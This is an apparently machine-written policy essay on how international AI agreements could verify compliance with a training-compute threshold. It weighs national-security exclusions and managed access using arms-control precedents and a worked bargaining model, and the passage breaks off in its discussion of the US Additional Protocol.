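# National-security exclusions and managed access in international AI inspections

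## What an AI inspection would check, and what it could reveal

AI inspections are a proposed way for governments to check whether other governments are keeping an agreement about AI development. Inspectors would visit the buildings where companies and state agencies create large AI models, examine the hardware, and compare what they found with what the owner had reported. No existing agreement provides for such visits. The people designing them draw mostly on nuclear and chemical arms control, where checking compliance is called "verification", and they use the same term. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) defines verification as any process that lets the members of an agreement judge whether the others comply, which includes the use of satellites and spies as well as visits.

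The hard cases are the frontier states, whose companies or agencies can train the most capable models. At present these are mainly the United States and China. Anyone who can establish that a data centre obeys the rules can usually learn other things about it too, possibly including military secrets. Harack and colleagues assume in their proposals that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work. They call the resulting problem the transparency-security tradeoff, in which a state believes that the openness it needs to prove compliance also makes it less safe.

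### Training, chips and compute

Current AI models are essentially very large sets of numbers, called model weights. Developers produce these weights through training, in which a program runs the model on an enormous amount of data and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. One complete training process is called a training run. Using the finished model, for example to answer a question or write code, is called inference.

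Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, and copying them is easy. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, or 7% of a two-terabyte drive. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of such a drive at about $90. An inspector has little hope of tracking drives like these around the world.

Training runs on AI chips, processors built to do the required arithmetic efficiently. Operators mount the chips in servers, wire the servers together into clusters, and house the clusters in data centres that need a great deal of electricity and cooling. "Compute" means either the chips' processing capacity or the amount of calculation done with them. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic, while FLOP per second measures speed. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's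 *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists that does not state the UN's own position, gives the case for checking compute instead of data or algorithms: frontier models cannot do without it, it is bulky enough to detect, and it can be counted. Supply is also concentrated, with a single manufacturer, TSMC, making about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

### A reference agreement

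Most proposals therefore contain a compute threshold, an amount of calculation above which a training run falls under the rules. The reference agreement from here on is a simplified version in which every party must declare any training run above 10^25 FLOP before it starts.

This simplified illustration stays close to the reference case for the United States and China in Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026), in which the two governments declare and monitor runs above "a specified quantity of computation." Daley gives no figure. He also warns that two parties would not be enough in practice, since other countries host relevant chips and cloud services. Neither the illustration nor Daley's case caps what anyone may build. A party may go ahead with a run it has declared, and the other side gets warning of it.

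Suppose a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and training achieves 40% of that because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. A training run of 10^25 operations then needs 10^25 / (0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 6.9 million chip-hours. Five thousand chips would finish it in 58 days. That is an industrial project, but no longer an exceptional one. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) put the training compute of the most powerful models of 2024 at roughly 10^25 FLOP. According to the Scientific Advisory Board's brief, frontier training compute has doubled about every six months over the past decade. Two more years at that rate would multiply it by sixteen. Negotiators would probably pick a higher number and revise it, but the reasoning is the same at any level.

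Such a threshold is also only a proxy for capability, which is what governments worry about. Daley points out that better algorithms can let a run below the threshold produce a model that the threshold was meant to catch.

### Declarations, routine visits, challenge inspections

A declaration is a party's own report. Baker and colleagues separate declarations of ownership, which list who holds how many chips and where, from declarations of use, which describe what the chips did. Declarations of use are far more sensitive because in this scheme they would include model weights, training data and training code. Baker and colleagues therefore want technology that can check the contents without exposing them.

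Declarations can be false or incomplete. Under the reference agreement, incompleteness is the main worry, because a cheating government would file no report on its forbidden run rather than a misleading one. It would either hide the run among other work at a data centre the inspectors know about or carry it out at one they don't.

Routine inspections cover known sites, follow a schedule or quota, and don't require suspicion of a violation. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, provided for 18 on-site inspections a year, according to Wasil and colleagues. It expired in February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material stays civilian, carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year across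 more than 1,300 facilities, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026). More intrusive arrangements keep inspectors at the site. For thirteen years, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

In a challenge inspection, a party that suspects another of cheating demands a visit at short notice, possibly to an undeclared site. In principle, this could expose a hidden data centre. But although the Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed challenge inspections since 1997, Baker and colleagues, relying on a 2021 source, report that none had taken place. Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute this to politics, since states are reluctant to accuse a violator backed by a great power. They would let anomalies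 in monitoring data trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. In Daley's version, a jointly run technical body would similarly compare records with chip inventories and request access when the two do not match.

The choice of inspectors also matters. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties and found that bilateral treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?*, which draws on the same data, adds that such inspectors tend to get deep access to particular items, while international bodies get broader access to areas. If a US–China agreement followed precedent, American officials would closely inspect racks of chips in China.

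### Inside the data centre

Imagine a data centre with 10,000 chips of the kind assumed above. Over 90 days, its owner has declared no run above the threshold. What would an inspector need to see to believe that?

Inspectors would first count the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a low-tech method that could start as soon as governments allowed it: inspectors walk through the building, count the chips, and install cameras so that none can leave unnoticed. Wasil and colleagues propose giving each chip a unique identifier and checking the identifiers against the declared inventory. The count gives the maximum amount of computing the site could have done. Ten thousand chips over 90 days supply 21.6 million chip-hours, enough for three runs at the threshold, so this site needs a closer look.

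If inspectors repeat the same count across a country, a rival learns how much computing the state could turn to a new purpose, and how fast. Daley lists this speed of mobilisation, and the bottlenecks that limit it, among the things a monitor could learn. Baker and colleagues are less worried about ownership data. They argue that it is of little direct use to competitors, and that Washington and Moscow told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were despite the fear of helping an enemy choose targets. Their argument is reasonable for commercial data centres, but weaker for an intelligence agency's site if the fact that the agency uses the building is itself secret.

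The inspector would next check how the chips are connected. Chips that train a model together must exchange results constantly, whereas chips that answer users' questions can work in small groups. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links among themselves and a low-bandwidth link to everything else, which could carry text but not the updates that training requires. A site built entirely this way could hardly take part in a large training run. Checking this means examining cables, switches and network traffic, which could reveal part of how a laboratory organises training, its most valuable process. Harack and colleagues assume, pessimistically, that developers will learn to spread a run over many distant sites with little loss of efficiency, and Scher and Thiergart conclude that even fairly small data centres may need monitoring. That would bring more buildings into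 scope, including some that belong to defence ministries.

If the site could support a training run, inspectors next check what its chips were doing. Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, in which the operator keeps a register of chip activity, the verifier confirms as much of it as possible, and both then examine the unconfirmed remainder. Suppose inspectors have confirmed that 15 million of the 21.6 million chip-hours were inference for paying customers. The remaining 6.6 million is slightly less than the 6.9 million that a forbidden run would take, so the site passes.

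But it passes only if the inspector assumes 40% utilisation. A developer that achieves 50% needs just 5.6 million chip-hours, so the run would fit within the unexplained chip-hours. The inspector therefore has to ask how efficiently the operator can train, which a laboratory ahead of its competitors would rather keep secret. The inspector also has to consider sites together, because three data centres with 2.5 million unexplained chip-hours each have enough for the run between them. Daley mentions that utilisation records also reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, and outages that show how reliable a country's computing base is.

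Inspectors can use logs to test the owner's account. Wasil and colleagues propose that chips keep activity logs, which would show whether they ran only approved code and stayed within agreed limits. They also list doctored logs as a way to evade this check, so inspectors would need to check the hardware for tampering too. A log detailed enough to be useful shows when jobs ran and perhaps for whom. Even with the names removed, a large block of work for no commercial customer may suggest that the site serves the military.

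Lastly, inspectors would examine the workload, meaning the program and its data. Outside measurements probably can't establish what the workload was. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power consumption and similar readings can reliably classify the work of chips when a well-resourced state is trying to disguise it. A stronger test is to rerun part of the declared work on computers that both sides trust and see whether the results match. Those computers would have to hold the code, the data and intermediate versions of the weights. Someone who could read all that would know how the laboratory trains its models and could steal the model.

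The observations that best show whether a party is complying thus tend to reveal the most sensitive information. This depends partly on the rule being checked. Baker and colleagues note that a limit on how many chips a state may own would require only ownership declarations and a search for hidden clusters, since it would not matter what the chips did. The reference agreement restricts what parties do with their chips, so inspectors need more intrusive access. Daley observes that even narrow compliance reports may reveal a model's development schedule when combined with satellite images and information about hiring and supply-chain movements, and that a rival can keep the data and analyse it again later with better tools.

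### Duties that follow status, duties that follow activity

Unlike the arrangements discussed so far, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, gives its parties different duties depending on their status. It counts as a nuclear-weapon state any country that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five members qualify: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. All other members are non-nuclear-weapon states, which promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept IAEA inspection of the nuclear material in all their peaceful activities. The treaty does not require the five to accept such inspection, though they have opened some civilian facilities to it under separate voluntary agreements. Identical power reactors in Japan and France can therefore carry different obligations.

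The Chemical Weapons Convention bases a party's duties on its activities. All parties accept the same prohibitions, and inspections depend on the chemicals involved, which the treaty sorts into three schedules by the threat they pose. The reference agreement takes the same approach. Any party that trains a model using more than 10^25 FLOP must declare the run. A country without large data centres has the same duty but nothing to report.

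*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, with James McKeon, 2026) criticises AI proposals for often borrowing from the nuclear case without saying which part of it they mean. IAEA inspectors check that a state's civilian nuclear programme is civilian, while arms control inspectors check the weapons themselves, to confirm that rival states are respecting a limit both have accepted. The reference agreement is arms control in this sense, even though most of the buildings it covers would be commercial. Its wording covers a run for an air force the same way as a run for a chatbot company, so a frontier state is unlikely to sign it in that form.

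An inspected state would probably ask for three concessions. A national-security exclusion exempts certain places, activities or information from inspection, and the chips it covers become excluded compute, which inspectors may not examine. Managed access lets inspectors into a site under agreed limits on what they may see, touch, record or take away. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), for instance, suggests that inspectors visit only the largest clusters and check randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with the remote monitors. Protection of model details keeps weights, data and code hidden from inspectors even while they test a claim about them, for example with a device that reads the secret material and reports only yes or no.

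## Why frontier states would ask for limits on inspection

Each of these concessions makes an agreement harder to verify. The case for granting them anyway rests on four premises:

1. An agreement on frontier AI is worth little without the United States and China.
2. Neither of them would accept unrestricted access to its data centres.
3. Limits on access would lower the cost of inspection enough for both to agree to it.
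4. What inspectors could still examine would be worth having.

The argument depends on all four. If the last one fails, for instance, the two governments could sign an agreement that reassures everyone even though it allows very little verification.

### An agreement without the two leaders

The reference agreement is a warning system. If only the United States joined, it would tell China about its largest training runs in advance and learn nothing in return, and China would be in the same position if it joined alone. An agreement that left out both countries would provide almost no information about the most capable models, because other countries rarely train them.

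The case for an agreement between only the United States and China is weaker at lower levels of compute. Companies in several other countries could plausibly assemble the five thousand chips needed for a training run at the threshold, and Daley also mentions foreign cloud services. American and Chinese signatures are therefore necessary but probably not sufficient.

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China trails in frontier models and in the hardware to run them, so a rule that slows everyone down helps it catch up. They would rather deny China chips, manufacturing tools, cloud access and talent while the United States and its allies still control them, and they cite estimates that this control has a half-life of five to ten years.

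Denying China chips might keep it behind, but it would give Washington no information about what Chinese laboratories were doing with the chips they already had. The reference agreement is meant to provide that information. The argument is also weaker against a duty to declare than against a cap, since a declared run can go ahead. Daley does accept a version of it, conceding that if a lead in AI turned out to be decisive and lasting, advance warning would erode that lead and the leading country would have no reason to join.

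### How inspection can make a state less safe

Arms races are expensive, and a state that wants to prove it isn't arming can let its rival inspect it. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that governments seldom do this because an inspection would show the rival more than whether the state is complying.

The model is a bargaining game between two states, a builder and a monitor. The builder can secretly try to arm, and the monitor can respond with war, sanctions or its own arms build-up, all of which are costly. Both can avoid those costs through a deal in which the builder refrains from arming and the monitor offers it better terms on whatever they are disputing. The builder also decides whether to allow monitoring, which makes the monitor more likely to catch a secret attempt to arm. Monitoring may also improve the monitor's prospects if the deal collapses, because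 inspectors can note targets, recruit informants and find weak points in the builder's defences.

A deal therefore has to meet two requirements. The monitor must be likely enough to catch cheating that cheating isn't worthwhile, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. And the inspections must not reveal so much that the monitor would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal, which they call the security requirement.

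Putting invented numbers into their inequalities shows how meeting one requirement can make another harder to meet. Suppose the disputed benefits are worth 1 in every period and each period counts for 90% of the one before, so that lasting peace is worth 10 in total. Without a deal, the monitor acts at once and ends up with 6, while the builder ends up with 3. Conflict destroys the remaining 1, which a deal would save. If the builder managed to arm, its prospects would rise from 3 to 7. A secret attempt uses up 0.1 per period and succeeds one time in five.

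Suppose at first that monitoring reveals nothing except cheating. If p is the chance that the monitor detects an attempt, cheating doesn't pay when

0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8 × p) × 1 ≥ −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × (7 − 3)

The left side is the builder's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain. The builder loses the saving of 1 if the attempt succeeds, because everyone then knows about the new weapon, or if the attempt fails and the monitor detects it. The inequality holds when p is at least 0.61. A monitor whose satellites and spies detect only three attempts in ten can't make the deal on those terms, so it asks for inspections.

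Now suppose inspections leak information. The builder can always expel the inspectors and arm openly, which here is worth −0.1 + 0.9 × (0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × 3) = 3.32. The monitor can attack in the next period, while the builder is still exposed. A deal has to leave each of them at least as well off as walking out would, so the sum of 1 for the current period, 3.32, and 0.9 times the monitor's expected payoff from a conflict must not exceed 10.

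An inspection scheme that catches 70% of attempts and shifts 0.2 of military advantage to the monitor gives a sum of 1 + 3.32 + 0.9 × 6.2 = 9.90, so the deal holds. This shift also raises the detection rate needed to deter cheating, but only to 66%. A more intrusive scheme that catches 90% of attempts and shifts 0.5 raises the sum to 10.17, so there is no deal, even though the verification is better.

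Coe and Vaynman also show that if monitoring revealed nothing except compliance, some level of it would always support a deal, however tempted the builder was to cheat. In their theory, mistrust prevents arms control only when the inspections that would overcome it also expose other things. This is the best theoretical support for the concessions, because a limit that protects much of this other information while reducing detection only a little can make an impossible deal possible.

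The theory assumes, though, that little arming can happen within a single period, so the monitor has time to react. That assumption fits battleships well but a 58-day training run less well. Daley warns that inspectors who discover a forbidden run after the developer has trained and copied the model have provided information but no warning.

The severity of the tradeoff depends a good deal on the technology. In Daley's summary of *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), which studies technologies with both civilian and military uses, two properties matter: how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian use, and how deeply the technology is integrated into civilian industry. Missiles in fixed silos are large, stationary and easy to recognise. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the plant around it may contain valuable processes that have nothing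 to do with weapons. In the bargaining game, inspectors need more access when military use is hard to distinguish, and that access exposes more when the technology is deeply integrated into civilian industry. Biotechnology has both problems, and the Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing verification system. Daley adds that disputes over biodefence, commercial confidentiality and export controls also helped defeat the attempt to create one.

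Daley puts frontier compute between these cases. A large cluster, like a silo, is hard to hide. But it may run permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs, which look much alike from outside.

### Governments that refused to be looked at

The clearest evidence that a great power would refuse unrestricted access is that the United States once rejected its own proposal for it. In the early 1980s, American and Soviet negotiators were discussing what became the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated both countries' land-based missiles of that range. Because the missiles travelled on mobile launchers and satellites could lose track of them, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections at sites connected with missiles. The Soviet Union refused. According to Coe and Vaynman, American policymakers then concluded that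 they could not accept the proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would have come close to stealth technology, radar and industrial processes.

Britain objected to inspections between the world wars because the Admiralty feared they would reveal that stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. Britain was relying on other countries not to know about the shortage, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard." A state may thus want to hide a shortage as much as a secret weapon. This matters for AI because the United States restricts China's access to advanced chips. A full inventory of Chinese data centres would show Washington how well the restrictions were working and perhaps where smuggled chips had gone.

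Iraq in the 1990s is the case with the worst outcome. The office responsible for concealing Iraq's weapons programmes also handled Saddam Hussein's personal security, and his palaces were large enough to hide weapons work. Inspectors had good reason to want access to both, but Saddam could reasonably fear granting it because the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him and, by Coe and Vaynman's account, the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but senior American officials took its obstruction as evidence that it still had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

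The Iraqi case suggests another reason to write limits into an agreement beforehand. When a government blocks inspectors at the gate, the other side can't tell whether the government is hiding a violation or a legitimate secret. If both sides have already agreed that a certain room is closed, inspectors learn nothing new from being kept out of it.

Coe and Vaynman describe nearly unrestricted access in countries that had just lost a war. The Allies supervised German disarmament after the First World War, and the Iraq Survey Group searched Iraq after the invasion. None of the undefeated great powers in their study accepted anything similar. The study covers selected cases, so it can't prove that no such power ever would, but Coe and Vaynman estimate that the arms races they examine account for almost 40% of all the world's arming over two centuries.

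### What Washington and Beijing have said

The public record on AI is thinner and mostly concerns preliminary talks. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* describes a May 2024 meeting in Geneva as the only official US–China dialogue on AI up to the spring of 2026. *MAD problem*, citing people familiar with the meeting, reports that Washington sent security officials and technical experts, while Beijing sent political officials who would not discuss AI safety until the United States lifted its controls on chip exports. The same article reports that some in China fear that sharing safety data is a ruse for stealing technology. It also cites Tong Zhao, a nuclear arms control specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, as saying that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a side whose technology is superior. Dodge and Hochberg believe that such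 an agreement would favour China, whereas many Chinese strategists seem to expect that it would favour the United States.

In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named with Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear what kind of incident would be reported or what the notifications would contain. Even this modest arrangement raises the problem of secrecy. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that whether the channel lasts would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September result might already be close to the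 most that the two countries could agree on.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the plan in more detail in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Treasury released the speech the same day, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). He expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying that "we should harbor no illusions about the differences" between the two countries. *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), a report for China's state news agency Xinhua, said the two countries were still establishing the dialogue.

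The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). According to VOA, no written statement from the talks contains this. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader understanding on AI safety but did not specify the guardrails. It is unclear whether the new dialogue held a session.

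Xi called in general terms for communication and coordination to guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Three days before Xi and Trump met, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected. At the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence.

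None of the commitments reported from these meetings would require either government to let the other see its computers. This is consistent with both refusing unrestricted access, but it is weak evidence that they would, because neither appears to have publicly asked the other about it. It also suggests that access may not be the main obstacle at the moment. Trump objects to the rules themselves, so promising to keep inspectors out of certain rooms would not address his objection. China's best-documented complaints concern chips and American motives.

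*A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, from the Asia Society Center for China Analysis, finds that neither the United States nor China has an agency with clear authority to evaluate frontier models. An American executive order of June 2026 began a classified process focused on cyber capabilities, but the process is voluntary and several bodies are competing to run it. In China, the interested parties include several ministries, the security services and the armed forces. Any of these bodies might hold secrets that an inspector could come across, so a negotiator would need agreement at home before offering access.

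### Whether limits would win consent

Limiting inspections has sometimes won agreement in nuclear negotiations, but sometimes it has only shifted the argument to how many inspections to allow. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to visit suspicious sites. As Daley tells it, Nikita Khrushchev had proposed three inspections a year and Washington was asking for seven. Both numbers reflected political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, rather than calculations from seismology. The two sides also still disagreed about procedure and treaty language. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

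The INF negotiators did better in their second round, from 1985 to 1987. The Americans dropped "anytime anywhere" and asked for intrusive inspections at a single production facility, which put Americans at the gate of the Votkinsk plant. They also devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of a banned type without revealing details of the permitted missiles made there. American officials knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but they judged that the inspections would catch enough and that the risk to their own secrets was now much lower. New START allowed 18 inspections a year, two and a half times the number Moscow had rejected as too many in 1963, although its inspectors were checking deployed weapons and not looking for tests.

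Limits on access can help make possible an agreement that broader demands had blocked, but in the Soviet case they were only part of what changed. Coe and Vaynman report that Soviet leaders had also revised their view of the danger after concluding that the military was resisting inspectors mainly to hide bureaucratic excess and incompetence. Vaynman's 2026 book on arms control between adversaries links such openings to domestic uncertainty, for example after a change of leader, when a state that had expected deception may take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification. The same inspection clause might therefore fail in one year and succeed in another. A state can also withdraw its consent later. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts that Russia suspended its participation in New START's transparency process in 2023, a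 year after it invaded Ukraine.

Daley thinks that limits on access to AI facilities could make agreement harder. An inspected state that fears espionage restricts the data it provides, which leaves the monitoring state less certain that its rival is complying. Legislators, security agencies and other domestic actors, whose support is needed for an agreement, cite that uncertainty and demand stronger proof. Stronger proof requires more intrusive monitoring, which increases the fear of espionage. Better AI speeds up this cycle, because the tools that help a monitor find a forbidden run also help it draw other conclusions from the data.

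If Daley is right, politics partly determines the level of detection that a deal requires. In the worked example, the required level depended only on the payoffs. It was 61% without a leak and 66% with a small one, and a limit on access only had to keep detection above that level. In Daley's account, the required level may itself rise when access falls. He draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, in which opponents of a test ban emphasized cavity decoupling, a technique for muffling an explosion by setting it off in a large enough underground cavity. The technique was real, but opponents assumed it would be easy and supporters assumed it would be difficult, and the science did not settle which side had the right standard. An AI agreement would invite the same dispute over how large a hidden run inspectors must be able to find, and how quickly.

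Daley proposes two remedies. The first is monitoring channels that separate proof of compliance from all other information, a property he calls filterability. The second is joint technical tests before negotiating positions harden. As a precedent for the tests he cites the Group of Scientific Experts, whose work fed into the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, though that work took two decades. Coe and Vaynman suggest instead a third party that sees everything and reports only whether the state is complying. This works only if both governments trust the third party to be impartial and to keep out the other side's spies, and Iraq had reason to doubt that spies would be kept out.

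Some opponents would object to inspections however limited the access. Dodge and Hochberg expect China to cheat because, they argue, courts enforce treaties in the United States, while the Communist Party decides whether to obey them in China. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, but they also say that the other powers knew about the violations and lacked the will to punish them. Coe and Vaynman add that the French and the British believed intrusive supervision had worked while it lasted, and that British officials became worried as the Allies withdrew it. Versailles is therefore a poor argument against inspection, though it gives states quite a good reason to settle in advance what happens when inspectors find something.

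Dodge and Hochberg also make a stronger claim, that nobody could verify an AI agreement with an adversary. They write that computing hours, model weights and engineering talent do not lend themselves to inspections or ceilings. (They note that Claude 4.7 wrote most of the section containing this passage and that they edited it.) The claim is plausible for weights and talent but too strong for computing, since inspectors can count the chips at a declared site and calculate an upper limit on the work done there. Undeclared chips are a harder problem. Dodge and Hochberg cite a prosecution in Singapore over servers allegedly diverted with false paperwork, and a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking restricted chips through cloud services. If American export officials lose track of chips designed by American companies, inspectors will lose track of them too.

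The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* accepts talks and voluntary norms but advises American officials to avoid "binding commitments, and verifiable metrics" in any form. A milder inspection clause would not satisfy someone who holds that view. Nonzero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* gives the usual reply from hawkish analysts who take AI risk seriously, that Washington made arms control agreements with Moscow while the two were deeply hostile. That is true, but Coe and Vaynman's history shows that few of those agreements included inspections.

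Jeremie and Edouard Harris founded Gladstone AI, which wrote an assessment of catastrophic AI risk for the US government. They also interviewed senior arms control negotiators and published the result as "Arms control negotiators think there won't be a U.S.-China AI treaty". Jeremie Harris told the podcaster Liron Shapira that a treaty is a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it. He expects an AI accident with a large death toll to push Trump and Xi into a direct deal instead, but says the technology to verify such a deal confidently does not exist today.

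This is only a prediction, but it changes the purpose of the concessions. In the Senate, they would probably both help and hurt the agreement's chances, because they would protect American secrets but also let opponents call the agreement unverifiable. In an emergency deal between two leaders, there would be little time to negotiate them, so officials would have to use whatever access procedures and devices had already been built and tested.

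### What would be left to inspect

Partial agreements have been worth having before. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited only large warships, because spies and newspapers could track battleship construction without inspections. The great powers kept arming in other ways, but they spent less on those ships for more than a decade. The INF Treaty was worth signing even though American officials knew its monitoring would miss some violations. Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts this, because monitoring only has to be good enough to make cheating not worth the risk.

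Coe and Vaynman read the nuclear deal with Iran as a bargain of this kind. Inspectors received thorough access to reactors and centrifuge plants but none to military facilities, such as the bases where Iran had reportedly tested the high explosives that a bomb needs. Critics called this a gaping hole. Coe and Vaynman answer that access to the bases could have given the United States a list of targets, so Iran might have refused a fully transparent deal. They add that a partly transparent one may still have been enough.

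Their answer is persuasive for Iran because of how a bomb is made. Making the nuclear material takes large plants and a long time, while the later work on the explosives is small in scale, quick and easy to disguise as conventional weapons work. An exclusion for military bases left the explosives work unwatched, but inspectors were watching the production of nuclear material, which Iran could not skip.

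An AI training run does not divide up as easily. A military data centre with five thousand chips of the kind assumed earlier could complete a run at the threshold in 58 days without using any building that inspectors may enter. The code, the data and the finished model could all stay inside. Only the chips have to come from elsewhere, so obtaining them is the closest thing to an unavoidable step.

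Average detection rates are misleading here too. Suppose inspectors would detect 90% of forbidden runs at the sites open to them, and satellites and spies would detect 30% at excluded sites. If the exclusion covers a tenth of a country's chips, average detection is 84%, above the 61% to 66% required in the worked example. But a government that means to cheat will use an excluded site, where its 30% chance of being caught is too low to deter it. Inspecting the other nine-tenths would still give useful warning of commercial runs. It would prevent secret state runs only if the excluded sites were too small to complete one, or if foreign intelligence watched them unusually well, but a government that can define its own exclusions decides how large those sites are.

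## National-security exclusions and who decides what they cover

A national-security exclusion specifies what inspectors may not examine and who decides whether a particular building or computer fits that description. Even a narrow description offers little protection against misuse if the inspected state alone decides what fits it.

An exclusion is a clause that removes duties, such as declaring a site or admitting inspectors to it, because of the site's connection with national security. Managed access keeps the duty to admit inspectors and changes only how the visit is conducted.

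The effect of a clause also depends on which duty it removes. Suppose two states agree never to train a model above a certain size. A clause could bar inspectors from military data centres but still apply the cap there, so a secret run above the cap would break the treaty even if nobody found out. The reference agreement has no cap, so if a clause exempted military sites from the duty to declare, a secret military run would be lawful.

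### What an exclusion can remove

| The clause removes | Example in an AI agreement | What inspectors can still learn |
|---|---|---|
| A place | A fenced compound, whatever happens inside | How many chips are outside the fence |
| An activity | Any training run for a military purpose, wherever it takes place | How many chips a building holds, but not what some of them did |
| A class of information | The code and customer of a classified project | That a run took place, and how large it was |
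| An owner | Everything that belongs to the defence ministry | What companies and other agencies own |

An exclusion defined by place is the easiest to check, because inspectors can see the fence, but a government can move forbidden work inside it. One defined by ownership can be checked against contracts and property records, though a ministry can extend it by buying or leasing more buildings. One defined by activity is much harder to check, because a chip training a model for an air force behaves like any other chip, and someone has to rely on what the operator says it is for. An exclusion that covers only information restricts inspectors the least, provided they can confirm a run's size without that information.

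A treaty can assign the power to decide what an exclusion covers in three ways. The inspected state may decide alone, which makes the clause self-judging. It may decide first, subject to review by a court, a panel or a joint commission. Or the treaty may list the excluded sites in an annex, so that adding one requires the other side's consent. An annex can list buildings and agencies but not future training runs. It also reveals where the secret sites are, so a state may prefer to list what is open to inspection, which excludes everything else without naming it.

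### What the United States offered in 1967

The fullest record of such a clause comes from nuclear inspections in the United States, which does not have to accept any because it is a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT. In 1967, while governments were still negotiating the treaty, Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community objected to this imbalance. A State Department history, the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy*, explains that they expected inspectors to interfere with their plants' operations and learn their trade secrets, while competitors in the nuclear-weapon states faced neither problem. Attempts to fix this in the treaty failed.

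On 2 December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson tried to break the impasse by promising to open every American nuclear activity to IAEA inspection, except those "with direct national security significance." Britain made a similar offer two days later. The bureau credits these offers with bringing important industrial countries into the NPT, and notes that West Germany and Japan said publicly how much the offers mattered.

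The formal agreement, known as the Voluntary Offer, took effect in 1980. The United States gives the IAEA a list of facilities that have no connection with activities of direct national security significance, and it may add or remove facilities "as it deems appropriate." The IAEA then chooses which of the listed facilities to inspect. The United States may also withdraw nuclear material from a facility under inspection.

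Inspectors must use the same procedures in an American plant as in a similar plant in Japan or Germany, because the offer is meant to show that American companies carry the same burden. When the IAEA's members worked out the cost, they found that the United States and Britain had as many eligible facilities as all the non-nuclear-weapon states together, so inspecting every one would have doubled the inspection budget. Australia proposed concentrating full inspections on plants that had advanced designs or mattered in international competition. This was a sensible way to choose sites for reassuring foreign companies, but not for finding hidden weapons work.

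### Sole discretion

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme partly beside facilities the IAEA was already inspecting. The agency's board responded in 1997 with the Model Additional Protocol, which requires broader declarations and gives inspectors access to more places, sometimes including undeclared ones. Non-nuclear-weapon states urged the United States to accept it too. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004), the United States accepted the full text and added two provisions.

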